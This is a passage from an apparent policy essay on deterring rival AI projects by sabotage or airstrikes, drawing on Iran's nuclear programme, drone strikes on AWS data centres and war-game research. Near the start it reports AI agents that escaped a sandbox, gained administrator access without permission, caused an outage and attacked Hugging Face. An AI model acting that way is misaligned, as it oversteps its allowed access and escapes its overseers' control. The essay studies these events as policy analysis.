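If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, investigators could have traced them to an American company, but under the 2001 articles the United States would not have been responsible unless it had instructed, directed or controlled the company. It might still have been responsible for failing to prevent harm from its territory if it had known of the danger. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), it is unclear who is responsible for an agent's acts even under ordinary computer-crime law. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in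 Cyberspace* (2026) emphasises causation and whether the harm was foreseeable. After July 2026, a developer or government that repeated such a test with weak barriers could hardly call an escape unforeseeable.

### When a training run fails by itself

An AI company could also mistake a fault for an attack. How readily it should suspect sabotage depends on how likely it thought an attack was beforehand. Suppose one in ten large training runs disappoints for ordinary reasons, but eight in ten disappoint when a rival interferes. If the company initially put the chance of interference at 1 per cent, a disappointing run should raise its estimate to about 7.5 per cent. If a rival had publicly threatened sabotage and the company had put the chance at 20 per cent, its estimate should rise to about 67 per cent.

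These figures are invented, but they illustrate a problem with MAIM. Even if nobody carries out an attack, a believable threat makes ordinary failures look like sabotage. In the second case, a government that retaliated after every disappointing run would be wrong one time in three.

Repeating part of the computation on a separate system could rule out many hardware faults, though it might take days. The company would also have to investigate its own agents. According to Willison, they overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services on 4 July and caused an outage, a week before the attack on Hugging Face. They also gained administrator access without permission, which investigators would expect to find after a foreign intrusion.

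## Iran from 2010 to 2026: sabotage and bombing of the same programme

After Stuxnet, two explosions damaged the Natanz site in 2020 and 2021, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Few projects have been both sabotaged and bombed, so Iran's nuclear programme is the closest we have to a direct comparison of the two methods. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 show how bombing affects computing.

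### Two explosions at Natanz

On 2 July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked Iran's workshop at Natanz for assembling advanced centrifuges, the successors to the fragile IR-1. Iran had kept the workshop shut under the 2015 nuclear agreement and opened it after President Trump withdrew in 2018. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2020) cites an assessment that the workshop was Iran's only site for mass-assembling advanced centrifuges and could have produced several thousand a year. *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz* (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, 2020) describes the damage to the main hall as "likely irreparable", based on satellite images taken within days. The Council on Foreign Relations cited estimates that Iran would need up to two years longer to bring thousands of advanced centrifuges into service.

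Iran first called the building an industrial shed. Its atomic agency then admitted significant damage and a possible delay but reported no casualties, according to BICOM, a British research group that covers Israel. Officials said they knew the cause but would not publish it for security reasons. The Daily Herald reported that a video and messages claiming responsibility had circulated online, but no government came forward. Iran then announced a replacement workshop. That September, the Institute for Science and International Security found signs in satellite images that work might have begun beside existing tunnels south of Natanz.

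The second explosion, on 11 April 2021, destroyed the power system that supplied the plant's underground centrifuges. Intelligence officials quoted in *Blackout hits Iran nuclear site in what appears to be Israeli sabotage* (2021) said Iran could need at least nine months to restore production. Janes, a defence publisher, reported that Iran's nuclear chief played this down. According to JNS, the Jewish Institute for the National Security of America (JINSA) estimated a setback of almost two months, although it thought about 5,000 centrifuges had gone offline. JINSA is pro-Israel, so it had little reason to understate the operation's effect. The two estimates may also measure different things, since repairing a plant can take longer than making up the lost time with other machines.

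This attack is more worrying for a data centre than the hacking of substations in Ukraine, because Iran had to replace equipment inside a heavily protected site, while the Ukrainian operators only had to close their switches again, which they did within hours. However, the damage was apparently caused by explosives rather than malware.

Israel neither confirmed nor denied responsibility. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, called the explosion "nuclear terrorism" and implicated Israel, but withheld final judgement until an investigation was complete, according to The Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace. Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would install 1,000 more centrifuges and enrich uranium to 60 per cent. It had started by 16 April, according to Iran Watch.

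Enrichment gets easier as the uranium gets purer. By the standard formula, enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent typical of weapons. Davenport, Masterson and Kim of the Arms Control Association describe Iran's move to 60 per cent as a response to the sabotage. Iran might have done this anyway, because it had been expanding enrichment for months and wanted leverage in talks on reviving the 2015 agreement. But if the explosion prompted the decision, Iran lost some months of production and ended up closer to a bomb.

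### The strikes of June 2025

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and other targets from 13 to 24 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June with attacks on Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. The missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

Estimates of the delay differed widely. An early US Defense Intelligence Agency report estimated a few months (Fortune, 2025), which the White House called "flat-out wrong" (Council on Foreign Relations). Israel's military claimed to have set the programme back by years (Ynet, *Iran's nuclear program 'set back by years,' IDF says*). *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* (Center for Strategic and International Studies) describes any assessment of underground damage as necessarily speculative.

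American agencies later estimated a longer delay. Before the strikes they thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards in about nine months to a year, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). By that estimate, the strikes added roughly six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to. The estimate doesn't cover how long Iran's plants would stay closed. The strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. In October 2026, sixteen months later, the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged sites (NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*). None of the sabotage is known to have stopped enrichment for nearly as long.

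The main reason for the modest estimate is that Iran probably still has its uranium. Before the strikes it held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA believes that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan, but its inspectors left Iran at the end of June 2025 and cannot confirm this. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. A new inspection agreement followed in September, but Iran declared it void in November, according to the IAEA report published by Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran has declared but not let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Outsiders now know much less about the programme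 than before, though none of this proves that Iran is building a bomb.

After Stuxnet, by contrast, inspectors kept counting the cascades at Natanz. A state that bombed a rival's training cluster would probably lose any access it had negotiated to the rival's other sites. It could be fairly sure that the cluster was out of action, but not that the project had ended.

### The campaign of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. This time they concentrated on conventional military targets, according to Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026), although Israel hit a uranium-processing facility in late March. After two months of war, American agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Some analysts told Reuters that there were few major nuclear targets left that were easy and safe to destroy.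 Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, said Iran's uranium was probably too deep for American bombs to reach.

The Institute for Science and International Security found that the strikes had seriously set back Iran's work on the weapon itself by wrecking facilities and killing important staff (Vilches Arguello (2026), in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). This can be true even if the official estimate is unchanged. David Albright, who runs the institute, argues that although bombing cannot remove knowledge, killing experienced scientists destroys know-how, making it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

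Estimates of the number killed in Iran range from about 3,400 to 7,700. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

### The attacks side by side

Iran's response to Stuxnet is harder to identify. Between late 2011 and mid-2013, hackers repeatedly overloaded the websites of large American banks. In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the attacks, all of whom worked for companies linked to the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Some American officials saw the campaign as revenge for Stuxnet, but the United States was also tightening sanctions, and the group that claimed the attacks cited an anti-Islamic video as its motive.

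| Attack | Estimated delay | Reported dead | Who claimed it | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, about 2007–2010 | Langner: two years. Barzashka: no clear setback | None known | Nobody | Attacked US banks, possibly in response |
| Natanz workshop, July 2020 | Council on Foreign Relations: up to two years for advanced centrifuges | None, according to Iran | An unverified online group | Planned a replacement, probably near tunnels |
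| Natanz power system, April 2021 | Intelligence officials: at least nine months. JINSA: almost two months | None, according to Iran | Nobody | Enriched uranium to 60 per cent |
| Strikes of June 2025 | US intelligence: about six months. Israel's military: years | More than 1,000 in Iran, about 30 in Israel | Israel and the United States | Fired missiles and suspended cooperation with inspectors |
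| Campaign of 2026 | US intelligence: no further delay. Albright's institute: major setback to weapons work | About 3,400 to 7,700 in Iran | Israel and the United States | Attacked Israel and Gulf states, including data centres |

The delays in the table cannot be ranked because they are delays to different things. Losing a workshop for advanced centrifuges for two years might barely affect a country that can build a bomb with older models. Taking nine months to restore production at one plant is also different from taking six months longer to build a bomb. Most of the estimates come from governments or groups with an interest in making the delay look long or short.

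Only Stuxnet was clearly a cyber operation. The two explosions are useful for comparing hidden attacks with open ones, but of very little use for comparing malware with bombs. The death counts also make the hidden campaign look less deadly than it was, since they leave out the nuclear scientists whom Israel assassinated during the same years.

The attackers' aims also differed. Stuxnet's makers wanted to slow one plant without being noticed, whereas the 2026 campaign also targeted Iran's leaders, missiles and arms industry. By November 2026 the Pentagon had put the campaign's cost to the United States at $48.3 billion, perhaps a hundred times what Stuxnet cost, but most of that money was not spent on delaying a bomb. The nuclear programme had also changed by the time Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025. It had better centrifuges, deeper sites and nearly weapons-grade uranium, and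 Iran may have made some of these advances in response to earlier sabotage. Nobody can tell how the bombing would have gone if it had come first, or whether the sabotage postponed the bombing.

### Drones against Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the new campaign began, drones struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. By the next day AWS had confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the country, and that another had landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The Revolutionary Guards later claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support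 for the American armed forces (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should spare the others. The drones knocked out two of the three Emirati zones at once, so customers who had relied on one of them to back up the other lost both, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. Rented servers, storage and databases failed, which disrupted banking, payment, ride-hailing and food-delivery services.

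AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups elsewhere in the world and redirect traffic there. Most customers in Bahrain had moved by April, when the region lost a second zone and became unavailable. On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, AWS announced that it could not restore Bahrain or one of the Emirati zones, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Customers whose only copies were there had permanently lost their data. AWS promised a further update on Bahrain in early 2027.

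*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers* reports that Iran also threatened other data centres in the region. These included Stargate, a site in Abu Dhabi where OpenAI and its partners are building one of the largest AI clusters outside the United States.

### What bombing would do to an AI project

A few drones kept these sites out of action far longer than hackers have kept any power grid down. The longest blackout of known duration that hackers caused in Ukraine lasted six hours. A cluster that was out of use for 198 days would lose enough time for two 90-day training runs. Fire, water and the loss of power made the servers that the drones did not destroy unusable. The disruption also stayed in the region, whereas AP notes that earlier software faults at AWS caused outages around the world. In that respect the bombing was more discriminating than malware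 such as NotPetya.

The owner of a training cluster would find it harder to move its work elsewhere than most of Amazon's customers did. A bank needs only a small share of another region's servers, but a developer with 100,000 linked chips needs a comparable cluster, and computing capacity is already scarce. The model would be safe if the developer kept a checkpoint in another country. A copy in another availability zone of the same region would not be enough, because AWS places a region's zones within 100 kilometres of each other.

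The strikes are weaker evidence that a government would bomb a data centre to stop an AI project. Iran was already at war, and its supreme leader had been killed the day before. It was punishing a supplier to the American armed forces and frightening the Gulf states, not trying to stop anyone from training a model. The Gulf is also within easy reach of Iranian drones, whereas China and the United States would have to send missiles or aircraft deep into each other's territory. The Emirates and Bahrain later attacked Iran in response to strikes on their soil, and a nuclear power whose main AI cluster had been bombed could retaliate far more severely.

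The strikes did not stop construction either. Amazon kept its plan to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and the Emirates are considering how to spread out a major AI project and put parts of it underground behind blast-resistant walls. Iran began moving its centrifuge work to the tunnels after the 2020 explosion for much the same reason. The Emirates may be the first to learn how much it costs to bury a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily.

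## Whether a threat of sabotage is more believable than a threat of airstrikes

A threat to sabotage a Chinese or American AI project's data centres through computer networks sounds more believable than a threat to bomb them, because carrying it out would be less dangerous. Israel and the United States could bomb Iran's nuclear plants without risking nuclear retaliation. A government trying to stop a Chinese or American project would not have that assurance, so its threat to bomb might look like a bluff. A threat of sabotage may also worry the other side less.

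### Two meanings of credibility

Calling a threat credible can mean that the target expects the threatener to carry it out, or that carrying it out would hurt the target enough to change its conduct. Barnett and Scher's "Threat of Sabotage" regime similarly requires a state to have both the will to follow through and the ability to do real damage.

A threat of sabotage can be more believable than a threat of airstrikes even when sabotage is less likely to work. Suppose that stopping a rival's project is worth 50 to the threatener, on a scale that also measures its losses. Sabotage has a 40 per cent chance of stopping the project, and the threatener expects to lose 10 from retaliation. An airstrike has a 90 per cent chance, but the threatener expects to lose 80 from retaliation.

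| | Sabotage | Airstrike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping the project | 40% | 90% |
| Expected benefit to the threatener | 20 | 45 |
| Expected cost of retaliation | 10 | 80 |
| Net result for the threatener | +10 | −35 |
| Chance that the target finishes anyway | 60% | 10% |

Only sabotage is worth carrying out. A rival that made the same calculation would expect sabotage and dismiss the airstrike, but it would still have a 60 per cent chance of finishing. At those odds, any prize above about $167 billion would justify going ahead with the $100 billion project considered earlier, whereas at a 10 per cent chance the prize would have to exceed $1 trillion.

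A half-believed threat of airstrikes can still have some effect. If the rival sees a 44 per cent chance that the threatener would bomb, its chance of losing the project is 0.44 × 0.9, or about 40 per cent, the same as if it were certain that the threatener would attempt sabotage.

The result also depends on how much the threatener wants to stop the project. With the other figures unchanged, sabotage is worth carrying out once stopping the project is worth more than 25, and an airstrike once it is worth more than 89. Above 140, the airstrike is the better choice. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence might put the value far above 140. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. The fear that is supposed to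 make states sabotage each other's projects would therefore also make airstrikes more believable.

Governments may not feel that fear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. Such a government would have little reason to attempt even sabotage. A rival also cannot observe how strongly the government making the threat feels, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that the United States might mistake a serious Chinese threat for a bluff.

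A threat of airstrikes can be more believable than a threat of sabotage if the target could do little in return. The attacker's expected loss from bombing might then be 20 instead of 80, so an airstrike would bring a net gain of 25, compared with 10 for sabotage. Iran was closer to this case than China or the United States would be.

The saboteur could also try again. Three independent attempts would reduce the target's chance of finishing from 60 per cent to about 22 per cent. But attempts on the same cluster are unlikely to be independent, because the owner will look for the intruder after the first. Barnett and Scher list whether repeated sabotage is viable among the questions that still need research.

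### Deniability against coercion

The saboteur's expected loss in the example is low partly because the target may not know whom to punish. Suppose the expected loss of 10 comes from a one in four chance that the target identifies the saboteur and retaliates, inflicting a loss of 40. If the saboteur admits the attack, it can expect to lose the full 40 for a benefit worth 20. The sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of identification is below one in two.

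To coerce a rival, however, a state has to make a demand. A company whose training run has failed may blame its chips. Even if the company finds malware, its government may not know who sent it or what it must do to prevent another attack. The government also needs assurance that the sabotage will end if it complies, which an anonymous attacker cannot give.

A public threat makes the demand clear but removes much of the secrecy. If the rival's cluster then fails, the state that made the threat is the obvious suspect, so carrying out the threat does it more harm than it would have without the announcement. The state may still go ahead because backing down would damage its reputation. If backing down meant a loss of 30, the state would prefer to carry out openly acknowledged sabotage, at a net loss of 20. But a reputational loss of 40 would also be enough to make it prefer an airstrike, at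 a net loss of 35, to backing down. Public commitment therefore removes much of sabotage's advantage in believability.

One possible solution is to keep the operation secret from the public but not from the rival. Carson and Yarhi-Milo, in *Covert Communication* (2017), argue that leaders can convey their intentions to an adversary this way. They studied Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan, which each side's intelligence services could follow. In their account, a covert operation shows resolve because the state spends resources it cannot recover and risks both escalation by the other side and trouble at home for its leaders.

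Lindsey O'Rourke (2017) objects in *Article Review 76* that open action usually involves more of all three, so a covert operation may suggest that a government is unwilling to do more. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only six overt ones, and found that in most of the covert cases the stakes were too low to justify an invasion. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that when a leader cannot realistically act in the open, the adversary compares the covert operation with doing nothing. This answer works fairly well for AI, because bombing a nuclear power is hardly an ordinary alternative. But arming one side in a civil war is much easier to recognise as a covert operation than causing a training run to fail. To send a message, the saboteur would have to leave signs that a hardware fault could not explain.

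The target's government might then help keep the secret. A Lawfare review of Austin Carson's book on secret wars describes how rival powers often knew of each other's covert operations and kept quiet to stop a conflict from growing, as when Soviet and American pilots fought each other in the Korean War. A government could order its pilots to say nothing, but a private AI company has customers and investors who may want an explanation. Hugging Face, for example, published an account of an intrusion into its systems three days after it ended.

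States can also claim responsibility. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, point out that attribution stops being a problem when the attacker takes credit. In a 2018 study, summarised in UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, they argue that states which want to coerce an opponent tend to claim credit privately, while activists and other non-state groups do so publicly to advertise themselves. In a private message, a state could tell its rival exactly which work to stop. The message could also leak, as Wang Lei's remarks in Geneva did the year after they were made.

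Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) describes how American officials chose to disclose cyber operations against Iran and, after the 2018 midterm elections, against Russia. Officials then told reporters about plans to target Russian leaders and elites if Russia interfered in the 2020 elections. Such warnings put American credibility at stake, since the public expects the government to act on them. The operation against Russia disabled a well-known troll farm on election day in 2018, but The Washington Post reported that there was no evidence it had dissuaded Russia from later cyberattacks.

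### Denials that nobody has to believe

A saboteur may be able to let the rival know who acted while denying it in public. In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) tested whether a denial reduces the demand for revenge even when the evidence contradicts it. In their main experiment, 954 Americans read a fictional report that ships resembling Iranian naval vessels had sunk two American oil tankers. Some then read that Iran had claimed responsibility, and the rest read that Iran had denied it.

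The denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale. Average support for an airstrike fell by 22 per cent and for war by 19 per cent. Greater uncertainty about who was responsible explained about a third of the overall effect, and less concern for America's reputation explained about a fifth. Respondents also felt less insulted. When a second group of 477 people read the same story with Qatar as the attacker, the effect was about 50 per cent larger, presumably because a denial from a friendlier country is easier to believe.

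This is the best evidence that a state can make itself understood without suffering the full consequences of an admission. But even if a denial reduced retaliation by a fifth, the loss from recognised sabotage in the example would fall only from 40 to 32, still above the expected benefit of 20. Bloch and McManus also expect denials to matter less when the attacker is militarily strong, because people may think escalation too dangerous in any case. An earlier experiment by other researchers, about an explosion at a NATO base, found no significant difference between a Russian denial and a Russian admission.

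Hendrycks and Khoja avoid the problem by arguing that MAIM does not need attribution. A state has less reason to start a project if it expects somebody to wreck it, whoever the saboteur is. This argument is sound but limited. In the example, the target's chance of finishing is 60 per cent whether or not it can name the saboteur.

The argument is weaker once the project is under way. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if other communication fails, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". The target can only understand that message if it recognises the sabotage and connects it with a particular line. If it has several rivals, it also needs to know whose line it crossed, because satisfying one may not satisfy the others. Unattributed sabotage is therefore a poor way to make a state change a project it has already begun, though it can discourage the state from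 investing in one.

### Whether people retaliate less for cyberattacks

The example assumes that an airstrike brings eight times as much retaliation as sabotage. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider examined part of this assumption in a survey experiment, which they published in a journal in 2019 and describe on the political science site Good Authority. Almost 1,100 Americans read about an attack on US critical infrastructure, with the means (cyberattack, airstrike or nuclear weapon) and the severity of the consequences varied between versions.

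When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear. Support was therefore about a quarter lower after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same harm. That alone cannot explain an eightfold difference in retaliation. Most of the gap would have to come from other factors, such as the deaths that an airstrike on a data centre might cause and the difficulty of identifying a saboteur.

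Other experiments suggest that these differences matter. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans support retaliation in kind for cyberattacks but will go further as economic damage and deaths increase. In *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin argue that support for retaliation depends more on how covert an attack is (how certainly and how soon it is attributed) than on its type or material effects. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), an experiment with 2,025 Americans, examines how certain people must be of the attacker's identity before they support a diplomatic, economic or military response.

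In a race to build AI, the victim of sabotage would probably retaliate by sabotaging the attacker's own clusters. A state that was far behind would have less to lose from this than the leader would, so China's threat to sabotage an American project could be more believable than an American threat against a Chinese one.

The respondents in all these surveys were Americans, whose government depends on their votes, so the results are much weaker evidence of how China's leaders would respond. A halted training run also differs from the attacks in most of the scenarios because it kills nobody and most people would not notice it.

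### What players do in war games

In The Monkey Cage (2018), Benjamin Jensen and David Banks report on a series of games in which more than 100 military officers and students had to choose actions and deal with an opponent's replies. In one game, players represented China or the United States in a dispute over the South China Sea. They often tried to calm the crisis and rarely used offensive cyber operations. Players representing China preferred to spy, lobby and wait.

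Jensen and Banks then put a similar crisis to 800 people in an online survey. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18 per cent chose an offensive cyber operation. Jensen and Banks conclude that cyber weapons may be less destabilising than many people assume. The same result is discouraging for MAIM, because a rival has reason to doubt a threat of sabotage if people are reluctant to use cyberattacks even when they could escalate in other ways.

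Lower stakes may explain the reluctance, since nobody in the South China Sea game faced permanent domination if they waited. Players did use sabotage in the AI exercises that Abecassis described, but no published experiment appears to have compared sabotage with airstrikes against an AI project.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a much larger game, with 580 players, to examine whether cyber operations could lead to nuclear war. The players managed a crisis between nuclear powers. Some teams could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own was vulnerable. Overconfidence in a cyber weapon was the greater danger, because it encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces. Fear of their own vulnerability did not drive players to use nuclear weapons first. By analogy, a government might be more dangerous if it were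 sure it could disable a rival's AI projects than if it had doubts, yet MAIM works best when both sides are confident that sabotage would succeed.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports on simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the leaders. When two copies of Claude, whose threats were the most credible in the tournament, played each other, one used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. Between two copies of GPT-5.2, which also made highly credible threats, nuclear use began on the sixth turn and the game lasted until the fortieth. Two matches between language models are very weak evidence about governments, but they illustrate that a threat can be believed and still fail, since each side believed the other's threats and escalated anyway.

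Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that the effect of cyber operations on escalation depends on the political situation, which may explain why findings about it conflict. In relative peace, cyber operations can relieve pressure by giving governments a way to act short of fighting. When war already seems likely, the same capabilities can bring it closer, because each side has reason to strike before it loses access to the other's networks. If they are right, sabotage would be safest early in an AI race, when few governments would feel a need for it, and most dangerous when a rival seemed close to superintelligence.

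### How often cyber operations win concessions

The historical record gives little support to the second kind of credibility. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness collected data on 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014, and counted a concession after only about one in twenty. They think cyber operations are more useful alongside diplomatic, economic or military pressure than alone.

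This does not mean that a threat against an AI project would have a one in twenty chance of success. That figure may be too low, because many of the operations were espionage and never sought a concession, a government may give in secretly, and a threat that works may leave no operation to count. It may also be too high, because it covers operations that states carried out, which should be harder to ignore than threats. There is no equally clear figure for airstrikes, but the bombing of Iran shows that a government can lose its main plants without abandoning its programme.

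The Pentagon similarly concedes in its 2023 cyber strategy, which Bahrami and colleagues quote, that cyber capabilities held in reserve or used in isolation "render little deterrent effect on their own". Hurel and Mott likewise want cyber deterrence to be used alongside other instruments. For MAIM, this would mean combining sabotage with measures such as export controls or sanctions, which a state can impose openly and lift if the rival complies.

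An article in War on the Rocks adds that because cyber operations usually destroy less than conventional attacks, they may seem easier both to carry out and to endure. A rival may therefore believe that a government would carry out its threat and still ignore it. The rival has even more reason to do so because it may also doubt that the weapon works, since a secret cyber weapon is hard to demonstrate without losing it.

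### A military or nuclear reply

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state would carry out even a threat of sabotage. A severe cyberattack on an American project might draw a military or nuclear response, and they argue that China's leaders could prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. By their account, the United States declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike.

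The review's wording is less direct. It says the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples include attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, and on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems. The passage does not mention cyberattacks, but it is broad enough to cover them. The 2022 review also left the possibility open. According to Bahrami and colleagues, it rejected a no-first-use pledge because competitors were developing non-nuclear capabilities that could inflict "strategic-level damage".

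Neither review suggests that stopping a training run would qualify. Burning out a large cluster might count as an attack on infrastructure, but it would not cause the mass casualties that people usually associate with a strategic attack. Kreps and Schneider's research suggests Americans would consider nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack excessive. They add that in crisis war games, American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to answer it with military force.

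Conventional retaliation is more plausible. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. But Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire, and Hamas could not retaliate the way China or the United States could.

Even an unlikely nuclear response could deter a saboteur. If nuclear war counts as a loss of 10,000 on the scale used above, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would cancel the net gain of 10 from sabotage. The same risk would weigh against an airstrike, which is more likely to cause such a war. Wildeford and Delaney's argument therefore shows that neither threat may be believable against a nuclear power unless whoever makes the threat cares a great deal about stopping the project, rather than that airstrikes are the more believable threat.

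The saboteur also cannot easily make its attack more effective without risking heavier retaliation. Suppose that destroying the cooling equipment or transformers would double the chance of success to 80 per cent but raise the expected retaliation from 10 to 50, because the attack would plainly be a use of force. The expected benefit would be 40, less than the expected retaliation, so the operation would no longer be worthwhile.

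Sabotage could also lead to nuclear war without anyone planning it. In Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability Cyber and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Schneider distinguishes deliberate escalation from inadvertent escalation and accidental use. Inadvertent escalation seems the most relevant to AI infrastructure. If a saboteur cut the power to a data centre that also handled military communications, officials might think somebody was trying to blind them before an attack. The 2018 review's mention of command and warning systems shows how seriously the United States would take that. A saboteur could reduce the danger by choosing a cluster the armed forces do not use, but might not know which those were.
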